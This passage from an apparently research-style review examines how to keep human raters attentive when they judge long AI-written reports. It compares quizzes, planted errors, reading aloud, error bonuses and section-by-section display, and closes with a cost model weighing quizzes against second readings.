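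Westwood showed what an agent can do, not how many workers use one. In a reply, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI poses problems for surveys but argue that he and others overstate the case and confuse separate risks. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's writers works for Prolific, which has an obvious interest in the matter, and another used to advise the company. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers an analysis that concluded chatbots were not yet doing so. Two of the researchers also work for Prolific, although an outside specialist called the analysis rigorous.

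People may still commit much of the fraud in paid online surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found groups trading advice on how to get into these surveys. He says apparent bots are often people in other countries with poor English.

Surveys may be a bad guide to rating work, however, because ticking boxes takes little effort, so an AI saves little. It saves more on writing tasks. When Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts in 2023, they estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46 per cent had used an AI. The sample was small and the tools were much weaker than today's, but reading a dense text and writing about it is close to what raters of long reports do.

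A worker can paste a report and its quiz into a chatbot and get the answers in less time than it takes to read the first page. The cost of effort in Ho and colleagues' formula then falls to almost nothing, so a bonus for right answers would reward pasting. Gold questions and planted errors would measure the chatbot's accuracy, and the company would be paying workers for answers it could get from a chatbot directly.

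## Which remedies an interface for rating long AI outputs could use

Some raters spend more than an hour on one AI output and others about two minutes, so a remedy that suits one group may not help the other.

### How people rate long outputs now

The slowest ratings come from experts who judge professional work. In OpenAI's *GDPval* evaluation (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals ranked unlabelled documents, spreadsheets and presentations, some made by AI systems and some by people. Grading a task for the first time took an expert 109 minutes on average, compared with an estimated 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. Experts had to justify their choices in writing, and they agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time.

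Ratings of research reports tend to be faster. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied "deep research" systems, which search for sources and write a long report with citations. Five experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports on the same question, and 90 minutes when they also had to judge each report's relevance, coverage and citations. Two experts ranking the same pair of reports agreed only 55 per cent of the time, counting it as a disagreement when just one of them called a tie.

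Some protocols set rules about reading. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required raters to read both reports in full before comparing them, and limited them to 30 pairs a day and four hours of work without a break. A rater who reached the daily limit in eight hours would average 16 minutes per pair, or eight minutes per report, about half the time Hwang and colleagues' experts took. The limit prevents the worst fatigue but still allows a lot of skimming.

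Other projects use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an output should meet. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten raters with PhD-level training labelled 3,695 pairs of report and criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The pairs came from only 12 reports, so each report had about 300 criteria. Two people labelled each pair and a third settled disagreements. The raters had to judge what the report contained, without filling gaps from their own knowledge. This rule is sensible for finding out what a report covers, but a rater following it could accept a wrong figure if the criterion doesn't give the right one.

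In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged legal documents that an AI system had written at three intended levels of quality. Scoring a document against a rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes, and choosing the better of two took 1.9. The comparisons were quick partly because each lawyer saw the same three documents in three different pairs, so the lawyer had often already read one or both.

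The lawyers' choices matched the intended order 67 per cent of the time and their rubric scores matched it 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, the better documents were usually longer. Yang, Chen and colleagues reversed which document was longer in 300 comparisons, and the results suggested that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Length may be a real sign of quality in legal work, but a rater can judge it without reading the document.

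Experts in *LMR-BENCH* (2025) took about ten minutes per evaluation of AI-written code, including a short justification. Raters of multi-step work also have to decide which steps to inspect. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), software developers followed an AI agent's work as it happened, but they went back over its information-gathering steps for only 7 per cent of its responses. If an agent misread a file early on, a developer who was not paying attention at that moment would probably not find the mistake in the log.

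Few papers report checking whether raters are paying attention. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long AI-written text. Only 6 per cent reported filtering out poor ratings, for example with attention checks, and 22 per cent reported any procedure to ensure quality, though some teams may have checked their raters without saying so. Attention checks can also fail to test whether raters read the text. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026) describes one that told people to select "Strongly Agree" to show they were reading carefully. Anyone who read that line could pass without reading the story they were rating.

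### Explaining AI-written code before accepting it

Programmers have a similar problem to raters, because they often accept AI-written code without understanding it. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a comprehension check on AI output. In it, 78 novice programmers built a small web application for choosing courses. One group worked without AI, a second could insert AI-written code with a click, and a third had to explain each block of code in their own words before the software would insert it. An AI model from a different company marked the explanations from 1 to 5 and responded to any score below 3 with guiding questions.

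Afterwards Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI and introduced a bug that made the chosen courses disappear when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it. Each group had 26 people. Sixteen of those who had explained the code succeeded, compared with 6 of those who had inserted it freely and 18 of those who had worked without AI. The two AI groups differed by 38 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 14 to 63). Explaining the code also raised the average building time from 48 to 65 minutes.

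The effect is large, but it may not carry over to rating. The software asked people how the code handled "state updates", meaning how the program keeps track of things such as which courses the user has chosen, and the fault was in those updates. Questions placed in a text mostly help people learn what the questions ask about, and the same may have happened here. A fault outside the part the question covered would have been a better test of whether people read the code more attentively overall.

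The group that inserted code freely had no pause of equal length, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself may have contributed to the result. The participants also knew that something was broken, whereas a rater has to discover that there is a fault.

Researchers call designs like this cognitive forcing functions. They make people think deliberately where they might otherwise rely on a rule of thumb, such as "this system is usually right". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which such designs reduced 199 participants' overreliance on AI advice but didn't eliminate it. It also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past the obstacle. A reviewer whose deadline stays the same also has less time for the cases that matter most. According to *An Experimental Comparison of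 Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective designs frustrating. At first, 72 per cent of Sankaranarayanan's participants who had to explain the code called the requirement annoying or an obstacle.

### A quiz after each section

In a rating interface, the rater would answer two or three questions on each section before the next one appears. Nobody could write these questions by hand for every output, so a model would have to. The evidence that models can do this comes from code. *VibeJam* (2026) checked 27 model-written questions about websites that people had built with AI and found all of them factually accurate. The builders answered 76 per cent correctly, where guessing would give 50. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 98 to 100 per cent of model-written questions on what the code contained passed a similar check.

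Quiz questions about a report are harder to check than questions about a website's code. A program can confirm that a function exists in the code, but the answer key for a quiz on a report usually comes from the report itself and repeats any mistakes in it.

If the model under evaluation writes the quiz, its questions may concentrate on the passages it wrote most clearly, and raters will then read those passages most closely. Having another company's model write the questions, as Sankaranarayanan did for marking, reduces the problem. A program could also randomly choose different paragraphs to ask each rater about. Each rater might still neglect the paragraphs they aren't asked about, but a team would not all neglect the same ones.

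Raters could skip the section and search it for the answers once the questions appear. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) dealt with this in a study of code by leaving the code visible but allowing only two to three minutes for four questions. Slow readers might fail under such a limit even if they had read everything.

Tools that programmers already use have other weaknesses. *pr quiz* generates a quiz from a proposed change to a program and blocks the change until its author passes, with three attempts by default. If a tool repeated the same four-option question each time, someone who had read nothing could pass 75 per cent of the time by trying three different answers, so each attempt needs new questions. Product Hunt's *Commit Comprehension Gate* describes a similar tool that keeps its answer key in a hidden comment on the same page as the change, where anyone can read it by viewing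 the page's source code. Hiding the key better wouldn't stop a rater from pasting the report into a chatbot to get the answers.

### Questions before the report

A list of questions at the top of a report doesn't interrupt the reader. Someone could write the questions from the task before any model has answered it, and use the same list for every output. The model being evaluated couldn't influence the questions, and its mistakes wouldn't carry over into the answer key. For a report on a new drug, the list might include "What are the main side effects?" and "How large were the trials?"

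The time that questions add depends on how long raters get to guess each answer. Pan and colleagues allowed a minute per question, or 16 minutes for a 26-minute lecture. Five questions at that pace would add five minutes to each report.

The main danger is that a rater looks up the five answers and skims the rest. If developers found out what the lists usually contain, their models would also get higher ratings for covering those topics at the expense of others. An interface could limit both problems by drawing a few questions from a longer list for each rater.

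### Planted errors

Of these remedies, only planted errors directly measure what a rater is supposed to do. Whoever plants the errors knows what the rater should find, but it isn't obvious what should count as passing.

*Error Span Annotation* (2024) tested planted errors in short segments of machine translation, which raters marked for errors and then scored. Each rater saw the original translation and a version with an extra error planted in it. Raters gave the version with the planted error a lower score in 86 per cent of cases, but marked the error itself in only 56 per cent. A check based on scores would therefore pass many raters who would fail a check based on marked errors.

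The score check seems fairer, since a rater can notice that something is wrong without identifying the error. But it requires each rater to read both versions, which takes little time for a sentence but is impractical for a twelve-page report. For long reports, a company could show the damaged version to a random half of its raters and the original to the rest, then compare the average scores. This would show whether raters as a group react to errors, but not which raters are inattentive.

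Models don't always plant errors convincingly. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a model to insert contradictions into research papers and asked people to judge 50 of them. The judges said 34 per cent did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences. A rater could find those by noticing an awkward join, without remembering the earlier claim they contradict.

An interface can plant errors to train raters or to monitor them. *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for rating translations, does both. Its tutorial items show a warning and don't let raters continue until they give an acceptable answer, while its attention checks silently record a pass or a failure. Tutorial items may be the better remedy because they show raters what they missed, but silent checks measure attention more accurately because raters can't learn which errors are fake.

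*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) used 12 checks for every 100 segments. The equivalent for a long report would be to plant one or two errors and spend a minute at the end revealing and removing them.

### Showing one section at a time

Readers' minds seem to wander by accident less often when sections are shorter, and an interface can split a report into short sections without anyone writing questions or answer keys. This adds little more than the time for a few clicks, but raters can click through without reading as easily as they can scroll.

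A long block of text may also make people score carelessly. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) compared the interfaces of two annual translation competitions. In the older one, raters' scores for long documents matched their scores for individual segments less closely than their scores for shorter documents did. The researchers suspect that the long block of text discouraged raters, who then gave safe scores. The newer interface, which organised the task around the whole document and showed all its sentences at once, led to better agreement on document scores. So raters may have been hindered more by a lack of structure, such as a clear match between each sentence and its translation, than by the amount of text on the screen.

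Showing one section at a time makes it harder for raters to compare distant passages, and some raters do go back over what they have read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked the mouse movements of people comparing pairs of AI responses and found that about 18 per cent of them moved back and forth between the two. But showing the whole text does not guarantee that raters check it for consistency. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), the guidelines told raters to consider consistency, but they did not give lower scores to translated documents that the researchers had deliberately made inconsistent. Raters might need to read section by section first, and then see the whole report with a specific instruction to compare its parts.

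Dividing an output into sections also lets raters judge only some of them. In *LongEval* (2023), raters judged whether each clause of a long summary was faithful to its source. Scores based on half the clauses ranked the summaries almost the same way as scores based on all of them (a correlation of 0.89). Rating only half would save a lot of time when comparing models, but a company that needs to find a particular serious error has to have the whole report read.

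### Reading aloud

Raters could read the output aloud into a microphone while software checks that their words match the text, which requires no answer key. But a rater could pass this check by using a text-to-speech program, or by reading aloud while thinking about something else. Reading aloud added 14 per cent to the time per sentence in Franklin and colleagues' experiment, and would add more for raters who would otherwise skim.

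Reading aloud could also bias ratings in favour of prose that is easy to say. Reports full of tables, formulas or code would be tiring to read aloud, and a rater might score them lower for that reason. Having raters read only the summary and the recommendations aloud would reduce this problem, as long as they read the same parts for every model.

### A specific thing to look for

An instruction such as "check every number in the summary against the tables" tells the rater what to do, unlike a general warning about mistakes. The correct answer to such a check is often in the report or its sources. Hwang and colleagues had experts choose five to eight central claims in each report and check whether the cited sources supported them. This was one reason the time for three reports rose from about 48 minutes to 90.

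Hwang and colleagues compared experts with an AI judge and found that experts who chose their own claims often checked different ones from the judge. When both judged the same claims, they agreed on 69 to 75 per cent of the citation judgements. An interface meant to produce comparable ratings should therefore choose the claims, even though this draws attention away from the others. Software that highlights suspected errors could also draw attention away from the rest of the text, but one test was reassuring. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, the highlights never marked the planted errors, yet raters with highlights passed 69 per cent of the checks, against 65 per cent for raters without them.

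*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a simple rule for deciding when to check everything. In its experiment, an AI reviewer could look up figures in company accounts. Each lookup counted as three minutes, and each missed error counted as ten hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contained an error (27 ÷ 600). Checking a report with 50 claims at the same pace would take 150 minutes. If a missed error still counts as ten hours, that is worthwhile only if at least a quarter of reports contain one.

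A partial check still gives some of the benefit. The AI reviewer caught 32 per cent of the errors with one lookup, 48 per cent with three, and all of them with nine. The first lookup helped most because the reviewer tended to use it on a suspicious line. These results are weak evidence about people because they come from one model and 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, but it is probably a good idea to give human raters a search goal that starts with the least plausible claims too.

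Raters can claim to have checked a number without doing so. Asking them to copy the matching sentence from the source makes this harder, though an AI could still copy it for them.

### A bonus for each confirmed error

If raters secretly use AI, bonuses for finding errors have one advantage over quizzes. A real error is useful to the company even if a chatbot found it, while a chatbot's quiz answer is useless.

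Someone has to confirm the errors that raters flag. A rater who flags 60 per cent of a report's four errors and 5 per cent of its 200 sound sentences raises about 12 flags, only two or three of them correct. If an expert needs two minutes to check each flag, the checking takes around 25 minutes, possibly as long as the original reading. A small deduction for each rejected flag would reduce this work, but would also discourage raters from reporting errors they were unsure of.

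Paying raters the same for every error encourages them to look for trivial ones, such as comma mistakes, which Rapp and colleagues' fact-checkers did even without being paid for it. Payment should therefore depend on how serious the error is. Long reports contain more sentences to find fault with, so raters could earn more from them and come to see them as worse. To keep this from affecting the overall score, a company can collect the score before the rater starts listing errors, though it then won't reflect errors found later.

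| Remedy | What the rater does | Source of the answer key | Extra time | How raters could game it | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz after each section | Answers questions before continuing | Usually a model, working from the report | 19 to 38% in lecture experiments | Searching the text, guessing, asking a chatbot | Neglect of unasked parts; errors copied into the key |
| Questions before the report | Guesses, then reads for answers | A person or model, working from the task | About a minute per question | Looking up only the answers | Credit for covering listed topics |
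| Planted errors | Marks errors, some of them fake | Whoever planted them | Small, if few errors | Looking for awkward joins | Lower scores if the errors remain |
| Reading aloud | Reads the text into a microphone | None needed | 14% or more | Using a synthetic voice | Preference for simple prose |
| Bonus per confirmed error | Lists errors for payment | An expert who checks the list | Perhaps 25 minutes of expert time | Listing trivial errors | Harsher view of long reports |
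| Specific search goal | Checks named features or claims | The report or its sources | Up to double | Claiming checks not made | Neglect of everything else |
| One section at a time | Clicks through short sections | None needed | Almost none | Clicking without reading | Contradictions harder to notice |

### What a quiz must achieve to be worth its time

A company that pays for quizzes could spend the same money on having a second person read some of the reports. A rough calculation shows which would find more errors. Suppose a rater finds 80 per cent of the errors they read attentively and 20 per cent of those they pass while mind wandering. If m is the share of the time that their mind wanders, the share of errors they find, D, is

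D = 0.8 × (1 − m) + 0.2 × m = 0.8 − 0.6m

Szpunar and colleagues' quizzes lowered mind wandering from 41 to 19 per cent, which would raise D from 0.55 to 0.69. The four two-minute quizzes lengthened a 21-minute lecture by eight minutes, or 38 per cent.

With a second independent rater, an error goes unnoticed only if both people miss it. Together they find 1 − (1 − D)² of the errors, which is 0.80 when D is 0.55. The second reading raises the share of errors found by 0.25 but doubles the rating time. If the company adds only 38 per cent more time, it can have 38 of every 100 reports read twice, which raises the average share found by about 0.09. The quizzes raise it by more than that only if they reduce mind wandering by at least 16 percentage points (0.094 ÷ 0.6).

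The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Report readers' minds wander as often as those of lecture viewers, and viewers reported their lapses accurately.
- Quizzes change error detection only by reducing mind wandering.
- All errors are equally easy to find, and the two raters' lapses are unrelated.
- The second reading takes as long as the first, and combining the two lists of errors takes no time.

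The table also shows the calculation with Welhaf and colleagues' smaller effect, a drop from 47 to 40 per cent. Their quizzes took ten minutes in a 52-minute lecture. The last row combines their effect with the greater time demands of Szpunar and colleagues' quizzes.

| | Extra time | Errors found without quizzes | Errors found with quizzes | Gain from quizzes | Gain from second readings in the same time | Drop in mind wandering needed |
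|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szpunar and colleagues | 38% | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 16 points |
| Welhaf and colleagues | 19% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 8 points |
| Welhaf and colleagues' effect, higher time cost | 38% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 16 points |

Quizzes do clearly better in the first row, slightly worse in the second and clearly worse in the third. The first row is based on 16 students per group. The second is too uncertain to show whether quizzes are better or worse, because the confidence interval for Welhaf and colleagues' seven-point drop runs from almost nothing to about 14 points.

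Small changes to the design could tip that balance. A quiz after the final section can't keep anyone attentive, since there is nothing left to read. Without it, Welhaf and colleagues' quizzes would take eight minutes and the drop needed would be about six points, so they would come out slightly ahead.

Second readings may also be less useful than the formula implies, because raters tend to miss the same errors. If no rater would recognise the 20 per cent of errors that an attentive rater misses, a full second reading adds 0.17 instead of 0.25, and quizzes as long as Szpunar and colleagues' need to lower mind wandering by only 11 points. Two raters also raise more false alarms than one. If each independently flags 5 per cent of the sound sentences, together they flag nearly 10 per cent.

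But a company can choose which reports get a second reading. If it picks the ones where mistakes would matter most, or where the first rater was unsure, second readings are worth more than the average in the table.

The result depends most on how much attention helps. If c is the extra time as a share of the reading time, the drop in mind wandering that quizzes need is

c × D × (1 − D) ÷ (detection when attentive − detection when mind wandering)

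Attention may well raise the chance of finding an error by 0.6, as assumed above, when the error is a made-up word or a sentence that contradicts common knowledge, but it probably makes less difference for a plausible wrong date. If raters found 60 per cent of such errors when attentive and 40 per cent when mind wandering, quizzes as long as Szpunar and colleagues' would have to lower mind wandering by 48 points for raters to find as many as they would by spending the same time on second readings. Their viewers' minds wandered only 41 per cent of the time without quizzes, so raters would find fewer of these errors with quizzes than with second readings even if the quizzes prevented every lapse.
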